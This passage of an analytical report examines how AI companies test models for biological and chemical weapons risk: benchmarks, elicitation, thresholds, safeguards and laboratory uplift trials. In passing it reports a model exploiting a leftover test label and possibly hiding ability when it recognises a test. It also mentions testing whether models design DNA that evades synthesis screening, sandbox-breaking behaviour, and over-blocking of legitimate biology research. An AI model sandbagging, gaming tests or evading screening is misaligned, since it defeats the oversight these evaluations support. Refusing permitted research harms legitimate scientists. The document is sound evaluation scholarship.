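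A model's score also depends on how many attempts it gets. Anthropic once planned to count a task as passed if a model succeeded at least once in ten tries, reasoning that someone could probably improve a model that succeeds 10% of the time. Such a model has a 65% chance of passing under this rule. Anthropic later gave its models a single attempt at AI research tasks, as did OpenAI. Google DeepMind first reported a score of about 0.15 on its test of AI research, then recalculated it to allow for several attempts and got about 0.72. The higher score is the better guide when a user can easily tell which attempt worked, which is often true of code but less often of a laboratory procedure.

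Meta had the most extreme gap. When other researchers repeated some of its cyber tests with better elicitation, the success rate on one set rose from 5% to 100%. Stein-Perlman still accepted that the model did not have dangerous cyber abilities, so Meta had reached a true conclusion from bad evidence. An audit of this kind can show that a company has not supported a claim in print, but not that the claim is false. The company may have better unpublished evidence, or it may be right by luck.

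Companies may have reasons to keep their methods private, since a good prompt could help an attacker or a competitor. Reed and colleagues suggest letting an independent body check the methods and vouch for them publicly, as they also suggest for sensitive test questions. But these reasons don't justify some omissions. Anthropic said in its report on Sonnet 3.7 that one set of biology tests had reached saturation and could no longer rule out danger. For Claude 4, it reported that its models were below the threshold on those tests but didn't repeat the warning.

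### Results before and after safeguards

A test of a model without its safeguards shows how much harm it could do if someone got around them or stole the weights. A test of the finished product shows whether the safeguards stop the attacks the testers tried. In *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations*, Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues (2025) argue that companies should report both, because either result alone can mislead. They found that companies rarely did so.

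*Mind the Mitigation Gap* (2025), by the same team at the research organization FAR.AI, gives an example using models that are long out of date. The team had no access to versions without safeguards, so they measured the models' knowledge with chemistry questions mild enough not to trigger refusals. They then rewrote the questions as requests from someone building a chemical weapon and counted how often each model complied.

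| Model | Chemistry knowledge | Compliance with dangerous requests |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 70–75% | 50% |
| o1 | 70–75% | Below 15% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 55% | Below 15% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 45% | Below 15% |

The knowledge test does not distinguish GPT-4o from o1, although GPT-4o was far more willing to help. The compliance test does not distinguish o1 from Gemini 1.5 Pro, although o1 would have revealed much more knowledge if its safeguards had failed. A company that marks refusals as wrong answers confuses knowledge with compliance, because a model that refuses to answer then appears not to know the answer.

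### Two reports from September 2026

The 2025 criticisms apply only partly to two later reports, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) and Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which are the same model with different safeguards.

OpenAI now states a threshold for each of its four main biology tests and describes the experts behind each threshold. The company also reports two scores, the original score and one that counts every refusal as a correct answer.

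| Test | Threshold, based on experts | Astra's score | Score counting refusals as correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting | 31% | 55.8% | 63.1% |
| Published laboratory protocols | 54% | 41.4% | 45.4% |
| Tacit knowledge | 80% | 63.3% | 90.0% |
| Unpublished laboratory protocols | 36.4% | 48.4% | 63.5% |

For the virology test, OpenAI has switched to the harder version that SecureBio recommends. The tacit knowledge result shows why the second score matters. Astra answered 38 of 60 questions correctly (63.3%) and refused about 16. It would have reached the threshold with correct answers to 10 of those 16, but the score alone doesn't show whether it could have answered them correctly.

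OpenAI concludes that three of the four results are above their thresholds and treats Astra as High. It also warns that two of the three tests may be saturated. The possible saturation matters less than it did for o3, because a company needs less evidence to treat a model as possibly dangerous than to declare it safe.

The harder claim is that Astra falls short of the Critical threshold, which concerns help for experts in creating novel threats. OpenAI used four tests of biological prediction, and Astra scored below the threshold on all of them. On one, which asks how mutations change a human protein, it scored 0.40 against a threshold of 0.60. OpenAI argues that this task is more constrained than designing something new, so a model that does badly on it probably has limited ability to do the harder task. This kind of reasoning was missing in 2025. OpenAI gives much less justification for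 setting the threshold at 0.60. It calls the threshold preliminary, says that setting one is "difficult", and cites internal discussions and a survey of 14 outside experts. Readers can see what score would have counted against the conclusion, but they have little basis for judging whether that score is the right one.

OpenAI was also candid about a broken test. The task was to find the one protein out of five that binds to a target, and some interim versions of the model inferred from a label left in the test software that there was only one right answer. OpenAI published the result and retired the test. OpenAI is still vague about elicitation. It says it tried "a variety of elicitation methods" and that the results are a lower bound on what Astra can do, but its descriptions of the four main biology tests do not list the prompts or tools.

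Anthropic treats Mythos 5.1 as able to help people with basic training make known weapons, so it does not need to explain away high scores on that threshold. It claims that the model cannot replace the rare specialists needed to develop novel weapons, citing experts who found it weak at original ideas, poor at strategic judgment, badly calibrated, and prone to mistakes that only a specialist would catch. On a scale from 0 to 4, where 4 means help comparable to a world-leading expert, the biologists gave the model a median score of 2. No expert has yet given any model a 4.

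Those reasons supply what Stein-Perlman found missing, but they depend on the judgment of a small panel. Two chemistry experts considered the model comparable to a knowledgeable specialist, while a third gave it a score of 0. Another exercise gave evidence against Anthropic's claim. Five biologists, some specialists and some generalists, were each paired with an expert in using AI to plan a defense against an engineered crop disease. The graders could not reliably tell the specialists' plans from the generalists', and the best generalist team beat one of the specialist teams on every measure. Anthropic agrees that generalists using the model largely overcame their lack of expertise, but says specialists kept a modest edge in spotting technical problems. The exercise does not refute Anthropic's claim, because these specialists were not necessarily world-leading, but it makes it harder to say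 what evidence would.

Anthropic is clearer than before about which version of the model it tested, but not entirely consistent. It says at one point that it ran all the evaluations on the final version, and two pages later that several scores come from an earlier version without safeguards. It also discloses that it limited an RNA design task to two hours of tool use and one million tokens, which lets readers question whether that budget was large enough. At Fable 5.1's public price, those tokens cost about $50, much less than a few hours of a specialist's time, so a larger budget might well have raised the score.

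OpenAI no longer has to show that high cybersecurity scores are harmless. Before releasing Astra, OpenAI said it could not rule out that the model had Critical cybersecurity abilities, and it later concluded that the model has them. OpenAI defines the Critical threshold as the ability either to find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or to plan and carry out novel attacks on such targets from a general instruction.

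*NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims* (2026) distinguishes claims that a model falls short of a threshold from claims that a company's mitigations are adequate. OpenAI has moved from the first kind of claim to the second, so an auditor now has to assess whether its safeguards would work. OpenAI reports how often Astra refuses a fixed set of attacks, half of them written by an attacking model that OpenAI kept out of training. It also tests Astra against attackers that adapt to its answers over several turns. These results are evidence about both new and familiar attacks, but they cover only the model's own refusals. Readers need separate evidence about the screening systems around the model, and about how well the model and those systems together would withstand people with more time than the testers had.

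## What tests for biological and chemical misuse measure

The meaning of a high score on a biology test can be unclear even when the company describes the test fully, because no test covers the whole path from a harmful intention to the release of a weapon. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (Peppin, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) describes that path for biological weapons. Someone forms an intention, settles on an idea, turns it into biological data such as a genome, makes a living agent from the data, grows and tests it, and releases it. If any step fails, so does the attempt. Companies mainly use four types of test, and each stands in for only part of the path.

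| Type of test | What the model does | What it stands for | What it omits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiple-choice knowledge | Picks answers to written questions | Learning the relevant science | Knowing what to ask, planning, and all physical work |
| Laboratory troubleshooting | Explains why a described experiment failed | Recovering from a setback | Noticing the failure, hands-on skill, equipment and materials |
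| Multi-step computer tasks | Uses software to design sequences or plan a procedure | Turning an idea into data and a plan | Whether the design works outside the computer, and who could build it |
| Expert red-teaming | Helps specialists develop a misuse scenario over a long session | Planning across the whole path | Whether a novice would get the same help, and all physical work |

None of these tests measures persistence. Answering a troubleshooting question takes minutes, whereas a real attempt could involve months of failed experiments and purchases that might attract attention.

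### Three common benchmarks

*Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* (Ho and Berg, 2025), an analysis for the research group Epoch AI, found that companies' model reports rely most often on three public benchmarks.

**WMDP**, the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, has 1,273 multiple-choice questions on biology and 408 on chemistry, plus a section on cybersecurity. Its creators wanted to help researchers find ways to make models "unlearn" hazardous information, and they removed sensitive material before publishing the test. Ho and Berg compare many of the questions to a science quiz. A high score shows only that a model knows facts close to a dangerous subject.

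**LAB-Bench**, from the research organization FutureHouse, tests whether a model would be a useful assistant to a biologist. Its questions cover reading figures, working with DNA sequences and finding mistakes that FutureHouse inserted into published laboratory procedures. Real mistakes may look quite different, and Ho and Berg point out that an attacker could look up the correct procedure.

**The Virology Capabilities Test** (VCT) comes from SecureBio and the Center for AI Safety. Each question describes a problem in a virology laboratory, often with an image, and the model must choose every correct statement from a list and no incorrect ones. The questions are meant to cover practical problems whose answers people could not find online. Ho and Berg consider VCT much more informative than the other two tests because it targets tacit knowledge, which experienced scientists rarely write down.

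The human baseline for VCT is 22.1%, the average score of virologists who answered questions in their own specialties with internet access. This is low partly because the scoring is all-or-nothing. If a question had five statements and a virologist judged each one correctly 74% of the time, they would get the whole question right about 22% of the time. Someone who was right about 90% of the statements would score 59%. A model that scores 58% therefore judges more statements correctly than the virologists, but not two and a half times as many.

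Companies also use different thresholds. Anthropic considers a VCT score notable if it reaches the experts' average of 22.1%, while OpenAI's threshold for virology troubleshooting is 31%. A model that scored 25% would therefore meet Anthropic's threshold but not OpenAI's.

#### Which ones have reached saturation

WMDP and the parts of LAB-Bench that companies use were largely saturated by June 2025. In early 2023, models mostly scored below human experts on public biology benchmarks, but two years later they scored well above the experts and often close to full marks.

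Changing the format can make an old test useful again. OpenAI rewrote LAB-Bench's questions on laboratory procedures so that models must write an answer instead of choosing one. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra still scored below the expert threshold on OpenAI's test of published procedures.

It is less clear whether VCT is saturated. Anthropic said it was in May 2025 because models had passed the expert average. Ho and Berg thought this was probably a mistake, since the best score at the time was only 43.8%. By September 2026 Anthropic's claim was better supported. It reported 58% for Claude Mythos 5.1, 59% for Mythos 5 and 55% for Opus 5. On an older version of the test software, Opus 5 had scored 59% and Mythos 5 had scored 56%, so updating the software reversed their order. VCT no longer reliably separates Anthropic's best models, even though they all get about two questions in five wrong.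 Some of the remaining errors may be disputes about the answer key, because the questions are so specialized that experts may disagree about the answers.

### Longer tasks and expert red-teaming

VCT also tests only single question-and-answer exchanges, as SecureBio's Cai acknowledges in *The State and the Science of AI-Bio Evals*. SecureBio has since built ABC-Bench, in which AI agents write scripts or procedures for individual biology tasks. Models that do not refuse can match the median expert, and SecureBio has checked some of their procedures in a laboratory. Such checks, which computer tests usually omit, show that a model's instructions can work when trained staff follow them, but they do not show how well a novice would do.

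Anthropic gives its models two long virology tasks that require a complete plan, and considers a score above 0.80 notable. Mythos 5.1 scored 0.81 and 0.87. Another test measures whether a model can design DNA fragments that would get past the screening systems of companies that sell synthetic DNA. Mythos 5.1 met all the criteria for one of ten targets. But the automatic grader can reject approaches that might work and accept designs that would fail, so Anthropic plans to drop the test.

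Automatic grading causes problems in other tests too. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, warns that a program can pass some tests on biological sequences by using simple features such as their length. Grading errors can also make a model look weaker than it is. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) reports that some models copied a stray dollar sign from the answer template, which made the grading software treat clear answers as missing. Beam's developer corrected for this before scoring.

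Expert red-teaming avoids rigid answer keys, but the result depends heavily on who takes part. Anthropic's red-teamers found that Mythos 5.1 gave optimistic plans, sometimes with quantities that were guesses or were wrong by a factor of ten. The model readily corrected these errors when challenged, but users who knew too little to challenge it carried them forward. A specialist may therefore get a better plan from the model than a novice would. Specialists can also underrate a model, because advice that is obvious to them might be what a novice lacks.

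The benchmarks LAB-Bench and VCT contain no questions on chemical weapons. Meta's *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) uses its tests to assess two catastrophic outcomes, one of which includes chemical weapons, but the tests focus on biological agents. Meta acknowledges that the tests do not cover every ability that could help in the real world.

### Epoch AI's verdict in June 2025

Ho and Berg examined the latest model reports from eight companies and concluded that the companies' tests did not give strong evidence that a model could significantly help people with basic technical training make weapons. They wrote their analysis a few weeks after Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with its AI Safety Level 3 protections, a stricter set of safeguards meant for models that could give such help.

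Their first reason was that the companies relied heavily on benchmarks, which made up about 40% of Anthropic's biological tests, 50% of OpenAI's and 80% of Google DeepMind's. High benchmark scores were hard to interpret because the questions lacked the complications of real laboratory work.

Companies often disclosed too little about their other tests for outsiders to judge them. Anthropic, which gave the most detail, ran a trial in which people planned how to acquire a biological weapon, some with its model and some with only the internet. It set a threshold of five times the internet group's score. That group scored 25%, so the threshold, taken literally, would be 125%, but Anthropic did not say whether scores could exceed 100%. Disclosing the range of possible scores would have been of little use to an attacker.

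Readers also could not compare companies. OpenAI's o4-mini was about as capable as Opus 4, but nobody outside the companies could tell how it would have performed in Anthropic's trial. Ho and Berg would trust outside testers more, since a company that finds a dangerous ability has to accept extra safeguards and delays. But outsiders tested less often and did not always get access before release.

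The tests did not resolve the objections of the most skeptical experts, who think the main obstacles are physical. They argue that an attacker needs manual skill that comes only with practice, and a well-equipped laboratory that is expensive and hard to assemble unnoticed. Ho and Berg take both objections seriously but doubt that they are decisive. Virologists do not generally treat manual skill as a much bigger obstacle than other obstacles, and many people already have access to suitable laboratories.

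Even so, they thought Anthropic was "largely justified" in activating the stronger protections. The tests covered a reasonable part of the path to a weapon, and on VCT the best models had outscored specialists in a field where practical know-how matters. Together, these made it plausible that a model could seriously help amateurs. Anthropic did not need proof that Opus 4 was dangerous, because it had committed to showing that the model was not and could no longer show this.

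### The dispute over weak evidence

Peppin and colleagues reached a more reassuring conclusion from similarly limited evidence, finding that current models did not pose an immediate risk. They also found that research on AI and biological risk was often speculative or methodologically immature. The few early experiments that compared AI with internet access had found little or no clear benefit from AI.

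Information is also only an early step toward causing harm. Peppin and colleagues cite some estimates that just 30,000 people worldwide have the skills and materials to make a dangerous agent. They knew of no study that had measured how better information affects the later steps, so they wanted researchers to analyze the whole process and involve more biologists and risk specialists. They also wanted more attention on AI tools built specifically for biology, though they judged that these tools were still too unreliable, and too short of suitable data, to pose much danger.

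Peppin and colleagues' criticism of the research has held up better than their reassurance about the risk. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* found in September 2026 that researchers often still had not shown whether written and computer tests predict laboratory performance. But the early experiments were small, so they could easily have missed a moderate effect, and they used models from the generation of GPT-4 and Claude 3. Several of the paper's authors also worked at Cohere or Mistral AI, which would face extra costs if regulators took biological risk more seriously. Peppin and colleagues do caution that dismissing the risk would be irresponsible, and their 2024 preprint describes it as a future risk that needs continual assessment.

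SecureBio's *The Role of Evals in the Biorisk Evidence Hierarchy* defends benchmarks without claiming that they settle the question. It ranks four kinds of evidence:

1. Theoretical arguments, which are cheap and prompted the early research but rarely convince skeptics.
2. Tests of models, from multiple-choice questions to long tasks for AI agents.
3. Uplift trials in real laboratories, which are far more convincing if researchers design them well.
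4. Actual attacks or near misses.

SecureBio compares tests of models to test-tube experiments in drug development, which are less convincing than clinical trials but much cheaper to repeat. A benchmark costs tens to hundreds of thousands of dollars to develop and a fraction of that to run on each new model. A large enough laboratory trial costs millions, and a new generation of models may appear before anyone can repeat it.

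SecureBio builds benchmarks, so it has an interest in defending them, but it is frank about their faults. It warns that testers might fail to draw out a model's full ability, that answers might leak into training data, that a model might recognize a test and hide its ability, and that a company might deliberately suppress a dangerous score. A model's usefulness in a laboratory could also jump suddenly while its test scores rise smoothly, as happened when coding agents became good enough for everyday work.

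It also proposes a way to connect benchmarks to real outcomes. Researchers would study the conversations from a laboratory trial, identify where AI advice helped or misled people, and build cheap tests of the same points. If scores on those tests matched the trial's results, developers could use them to estimate the effect of later models. This would answer much of Peppin and colleagues' complaint, but researchers would first have to find such a match.

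There is now some evidence of real attempts at misuse. The New York Times' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons* quotes Andrew Weber of the Council on Strategic Risks, who reviewed Anthropic's findings before publication and called them "chilling examples" of state-sponsored weapons developers using advanced AI. The findings are evidence that dangerous people try to use the models, but they do not show how much the models would have helped. They also concern states, whereas most thresholds for known weapons concern amateurs. SecureBio expects that even after a completed attack, people could still dispute AI's role, since the attacker might have succeeded without it.

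### Why it is easier to rule a danger out

Answering written questions is easier than coaching a novice, so a low score on a written test can be strong evidence that a model is safe, but a high score is only weak evidence that it is dangerous.

The difference can be large. Suppose experts think there is a 20% chance that Larch, the hypothetical model from earlier sections, is dangerous. The table uses invented numbers to show how a test result should change their estimate.

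| State of the test | Dangerous models that score high | Harmless models that score high | Chance of danger after a low score | Chance of danger after a high score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard test, strong elicitation | 95% | 60% | 3% | 28% |
| Hard test, weak elicitation | 60% | 50% | 17% | 23% |
| Saturated test | 99% | 95% | 5% | 21% |

On the hard test with strong elicitation, a low score nearly removes the concern that a model is dangerous, while a high score raises the probability only from 20% to 28%. With weak elicitation, the test loses most of its value because a dangerous model can easily get a low score. A low score on the saturated test would still be reassuring, but only about 4% of models would get one. As models improve, companies therefore lose their best evidence of safety and gain little evidence of danger.

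How a company should respond depends on how much harm each mistake could do. SecureBio argues that wrongly declaring a model safe is much worse than wrongly declaring it dangerous, since the first mistake could contribute to a pandemic. That supports adding safeguards even when the probability of danger is fairly low. But false alarms also do harm, because biologists lose help with legitimate research, some of which could protect people from disease.

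In August 2026, Anthropic reduced the number of biology requests blocked by Claude Fable 5 by about 85% but continued to bar sensitive work such as virology and toxicology, according to Constantin's *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026). Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports a further drop of about 40% from Fable 5.1 to Fable 5.2. Fable 5.2 still blocks most biology research tasks, and the less capable Opus 5 answers the requests it blocks. Organizations doing beneficial biomedical research can apply for Mythos 5.2, the same model with looser restrictions, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026).

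### How companies have decided since May 2025

Until Anthropic's decision on Opus 4, companies generally argued that their models were not capable enough to be dangerous. Anthropic said it had activated the stronger protections as a precaution because it "could no longer confidently rule out" that the model would help people with basic scientific training develop weapons. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI acknowledged similar possibilities over the following months.

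By 2026 Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta had largely stopped arguing that their models were too limited to help with known biological and chemical weapons, and relied instead on safeguards for Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Muse Spark. Google DeepMind still made that argument for Gemini 3.1 Pro, so of the four companies it needs the strongest evidence about its model's limits.

Some developers still use benchmarks to support a low rating. The *Beam Model Technical Report* rates Beam's effect on biological weapons risk as "Limited", drawing on four knowledge tests, including VCT, and two DNA design tasks. Such tests are suitable for this purpose if the model scores low after serious elicitation. If it scored high, the developer would need another reason for the rating.

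Companies now face the same difficulty at the next threshold. Anthropic's second threshold concerns help with novel weapons. In its 2026 reports, the company reaches the same formal conclusion about successive models, but their safeguards differ.

| Model | Known weapons | Novel weapons | Biological safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5, June | Treated as crossed | Not crossed, but "a much less clear judgment" than before | Expanded |
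| Claude Opus 5, July | Treated as crossed | Not crossed | Same as for the earlier Opus 4.8 |
| Claude Mythos 5.1, September | Treated as crossed | Not crossed | Expanded |
| Claude Opus 5.5, September | Treated as crossed | Not crossed | Expanded |

Anthropic gave Opus 5 the older protections because it judged that the model posed no more chemical or biological risk than Mythos 5. Two months later, it gave Opus 5.5 the expanded protections after finding that model only modestly different from Mythos 5.1. The threshold verdicts were the same, so they cannot explain why the safeguards differed. Anthropic was evidently weighing how close each model came to the higher threshold.

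### Whether the thresholds still govern anything

The threshold for known weapons led Anthropic to add safeguards once the evidence became ambiguous. Without the threshold, a company could have waited for proof. The threshold also still distinguishes some models from others. In June 2026, Anthropic judged that Claude Sonnet 5 would give only limited help to people who could not otherwise develop such weapons, though it was uncertain.

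For the most capable models, however, the safeguards triggered by the threshold are now close to permanent. Anthropic is unlikely to remove them from its next leading model because of a slightly lower VCT score. More tests of whether these models can help with known weapons will therefore change few decisions. It matters more to test the safeguards and to check that they are switched on. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes an eleven-month gap in Anthropic's protections, which no measurement of the model's abilities would have revealed.

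The threshold for novel weapons is less reliable because its meaning has changed. For Opus 4.7, it covered a model that could significantly help "moderately resourced expert-backed teams" produce weapons that could do more damage than COVID-19, according to longform.social's *Claude Opus 4.7 System Card*. Anthropic then changed the test to whether a model could functionally replace world-leading specialists. ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification* notes that Anthropic called this a clarification, but Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists it as an "updated threshold".

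The new definition looks harder to meet, since a model can greatly help a team without replacing its best scientist. The change may have mattered almost immediately. In June 2026, Anthropic wrote that Mythos 5 without safeguards could "significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors". That sounds close to the old definition, although Anthropic did not say that such actors could produce weapons worse than COVID-19.

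It is also unclear what evidence would now show that a model has crossed the threshold. Anthropic tested Mythos 5.2 in November by giving teams 16 hours to work on difficult scientific scenarios. Graders estimated that the teams would have needed 15 working days to produce the same work without the model, up from 8.4 days for Opus 5.5. But no report has yet scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and Anthropic again found poor judgment about which ideas were new or important. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, the blogger thezvi agrees that the model is probably below the threshold, but complains that Anthropic does not say what higher number would have changed its conclusion. He doubts that this method would catch a sudden improvement in time.

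Anthropic could argue that no single number captures the ability to replace a leading scientist. Since February 2026, its policy has relied less on whether a model crosses a threshold and more on an overall assessment of risk, according to *Section 2*, a summary of its report on Claude Mythos Preview. This lets the company tighten safeguards early, as it did with Mythos 5, but also lets it decide that each small improvement is not quite enough to cross the threshold. Anthropic could limit that freedom by committing in advance to treat the threshold as crossed if a panel of independent graders gives a feasibility score above a set level.

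Better evidence would have to include hands-on laboratory work. Ho and Berg suggest running laboratory studies at regular intervals, perhaps every six months, instead of for every release. They warn that such studies could overestimate how much a model helps if participants start with a fully equipped laboratory, or underestimate it if participants have less time and determination than a real attacker.

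## Experiments on how much AI helps people

In an uplift trial, researchers randomly divide volunteers into two groups and set both the same task. One group can use AI and the internet, while the control group can use only the internet. The control group's results show how many people would have succeeded without AI. Researchers assign people randomly because those who choose to use AI may also be more skilled or determined. Ideally, the people who score the work do not know which group produced it.

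Researchers can express the same result in several ways. Suppose 10 of 100 people complete a task with the internet alone, and 20 of 100 complete it with Larch. The difference is 10 percentage points and the ratio is 2. The odds of success (successes divided by failures) rise from 10/90 to 20/80, which gives an odds ratio of 2.25. A 95% interval around any of these figures is the range of true effects that fit the data reasonably well.

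The early trials used written plans. In January 2024, RAND reported that small teams planning a biological attack did about equally well with and without a language model, though the models sometimes refused to help. The same month, OpenAI published a trial of a less restricted version of GPT-4 with 50 biologists with doctorates and 50 students. Access to the model raised accuracy by 0.88 points out of 10 for the biologists and 0.25 for the students, but neither gain was large enough to rule out chance.

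### The 2025 laboratory trial

In the summer of 2025, the nonprofit Active Site ran a much larger trial in a real laboratory, which Hong, Kleinman and colleagues describe in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026). It had 153 participants, mostly undergraduates, with little or no laboratory experience. They worked alone for four hours every weekday over eight weeks, on tasks that model how someone could build a virus from its genetic sequence. The three core tasks were growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA, and producing a virus that is not known to cause disease. Staff gave participants goals but no instructions, and they had to choose materials from a list that included irrelevant ones.

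The 77 people in the AI group could use any of the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the usual safety classifiers. Firewalls blocked AI tools for the 76 people in the control group. Everyone received four hours of training in using AI before they were randomly assigned to a group. The staff who assessed the samples did not know which group each sample came from.

Four people in the AI group (5.2%) and five in the control group (6.6%) completed all three core tasks. The ratio of the two success rates is 0.79, with a 95% interval from 0.24 to 2.62, so the data are consistent with anything from AI cutting the success rate by about three-quarters to AI more than doubling it. With so few successes, three more in the AI group would have reversed the result, raising the ratio to 1.38.

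Hong and colleagues had expected success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it, and 75 people per group would have been enough to detect a gap that large. At the control group's actual success rate, they had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. By a similar calculation, a trial would need roughly 350 people per group to have a 90% chance of detecting a rise from 6.6% to 13.2%.

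Other measures suggest that AI helped somewhat. In the AI group, 68.8% of participants succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55.3% of the control group, and they succeeded about six days sooner on average. The difference in success rates narrowly missed statistical significance, although it was significant among people who attended at least 35 of the 39 sessions. The AI group was also ahead at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because someone who fails an early step cannot reach the later ones, so an early lead carries over to later steps.

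Hong and colleagues combined all five tasks, including two outside the core sequence, in one statistical model. They estimated that AI multiplies the success rate on a typical task by 1.42, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62. This is probably the best single figure from the trial, but they planned the analysis only after seeing the results, and the interval includes 1, which would mean no effect.

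The Frontier Model Forum, the industry's association, helped fund the trial and had a representative on the advisory board that approved publication. AI companies benefit from a finding that their models help little. However, the researchers registered their main outcome before the trial began and wrote their analysis plan before learning who was in which group, so they had little room to adjust the main result.

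*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues, 2025) describes a smaller pilot at Los Alamos National Laboratory. Ten employees with no laboratory experience tried to make bacteria produce a precursor of insulin, using either OpenAI's o1 model and the internet or the internet alone. The AI group did somewhat better, but with only ten participants, one person doing unusually well can produce a difference of that size.

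### A larger effect on computer-based tasks

Researchers at Scale AI and SecureBio found much clearer benefits for work done entirely on a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026), they tested 57 novices on eight sets of biology problems, allowing up to 13 hours for the longest. The AI models included o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and, from partway through the study, Claude Opus 4.

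Ten participants without science backgrounds answered the written questions over two months, using AI for one task and the internet alone for the next. The other 47 had backgrounds in science or engineering and could program. The researchers randomly assigned these 47 to work with or without AI, and most completed one long task.

| Study and outcome | Internet only | With AI | Effect | 95% interval |
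|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hong and colleagues, all three core laboratory tasks | 6.6% | 5.2% | Ratio of 0.79 | 0.24 to 2.62 |
| Hong and colleagues, typical laboratory task | Modeled | Modeled | Ratio of 1.42 | 0.74 to 2.62 |
| Zhang and colleagues, computer-based tasks | About 5% | About 17% | Odds ratio of 4.16 | 2.63 to 6.87 |

Zhang and colleagues describe the AI users as 4.16 times more accurate, but that figure is an odds ratio. The accuracy rates differ by a factor of about 3.4. On the Virology Capabilities Test, novices scored 5.1% without AI and 27.7% with it, above the virologists' average of about 22%.

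All the answers to the written questions came from the same ten people, who were not randomly assigned access to AI and knew when they had it. A few participants found some of the public test questions online. These problems make the exact size of the effect uncertain, but they are unlikely to explain a five-fold difference on the virology test.

Zhang and colleagues also report that 89.6% of AI users did not mention any difficulty getting past the models' safeguards. Some of the users' questions may never have triggered a safeguard, so the figure is weak evidence of how the models would respond to an open request for help with a weapon.

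### Why the results differ

Zhang and colleagues found that models working alone often beat the novices who were using them. On a test of molecular biology, the best model scored 49.2% and the novices with AI scored 25.3%. The novices contributed little and sometimes discarded a correct answer from the model. A person can copy the model's answer on a written test, but in a laboratory someone still has to carry out the steps by hand.

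Written questions also state the problem, whereas Active Site's novices had to notice that something had gone wrong, describe it to the model, and judge whether the reply made sense. The models gave them usable instructions for growing cells but often suggested the wrong sequences and materials for assembling DNA. The AI group requested its first materials sooner than the control group but was no more likely to request the right ones.

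Some skills are easier to learn by watching. Both groups in the laboratory trial rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model. Over the eight weeks, the AI users became less confident that AI was helping them, while the control group became more confident that it would have helped them.

How much AI helps with computer-based tasks also depends on what other resources people have. In one of Zhang and colleagues' tasks, participants worked on a long virology design problem and were given the key research paper. Those without AI scored 58.2% and those with AI scored 53.4%, a difference that could be due to chance. The researchers suspect that models usually help largely by finding the right literature. This result is less reliable than the others because the researchers accidentally left out part of the instructions.

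The *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from the British government's AI Security Institute, found that protocols written by AI are feasible in a laboratory. Written tests could therefore be a better guide to how much a model helps trained scientists, who already have the manual skills.

### A threshold that no score could reach

In Anthropic's weapons-planning trial for Claude Opus 4, the control group scored 25% and people who used the model averaged 63%, about 2.5 times as high. The threshold was five times the control group's score.

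As Ho and Berg noted, Anthropic did not give the range of possible scores. If the maximum was 100%, then even a perfect plan from every participant would have produced a ratio of only:

**100% ÷ 25% = 4**

No model could have reached the threshold, however dangerous it was. The same problem arises whenever the control group averages more than 20%.

| Control group's average | Score needed for a five-fold ratio | Largest possible ratio |
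|---|---|---|
| 5% | 25% | 20 |
| 10% | 50% | 10 |
| 20% | 100% | 5 |
| 25% | 125% | 4 |
| 40% | 200% | 2.5 |

A ratio threshold therefore becomes more lenient as the control group improves. A company could make its model look safer by recruiting better-educated volunteers or setting an easier task. The choice of statistic also affects the result. If Anthropic had compared the odds instead of the scores, the same averages of 25% and 63% would have given a ratio of 5.1, just over the threshold.

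A five-fold limit probably makes more sense in a risk model. The Larch example multiplied an attacker's chance of success, which began at 1 in 10,000 and had plenty of room to rise. A plan's score need not rise in proportion to that chance. For example, if a plan works only when three independent parts are all correct, raising the chance of getting each part right from 25% to 63% raises the chance of a working plan from 1.6% to 25%, a factor of 16.

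A company could avoid the problem by running a small pilot to see how the control group performs, then setting an absolute threshold. For example, it could treat a model as dangerous if at least a tenth of the AI group produced plans that independent experts judged workable. Anthropic activated its stronger protections for Opus 4 anyway because it weighed all the evidence together, but a company that applied the five-fold threshold mechanically would have cleared any model.

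The ratios from Anthropic's later trials are also hard to interpret, because the control group's score limits how high they can go. In one trial, biologists with doctorates who used Claude Opus 4.5 to plan how to reconstruct a virus scored 1.97 times as high as a control group. In a trial described in the model report for Claude Mythos Preview, biologists with AI scored 64% and those without it scored 37%. That ratio is only 1.7, but it could not have exceeded 2.7. Graders did not consider even the best plans fully workable, which is more informative than either ratio.

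To set a threshold, a company also has to judge how a trial result relates to real danger. Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 forecasters and specialists to do this in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*. The respondents estimated the chance that people would cause a disease outbreak in 2028, deliberately or by accident, that killed at least 100,000 people or did $1 trillion in damage. Their median estimate was 0.3%. It rose to 0.7% when they imagined that, in a repeat of Active Site's trial, 25% of participants succeeded with AI and 5% without it. They therefore judged that a five-fold effect in the laboratory would slightly more than double the real risk. These estimates are guesses, but a company that used them would at least have a stated reason for its threshold.

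### Whether companies test their leading models this way

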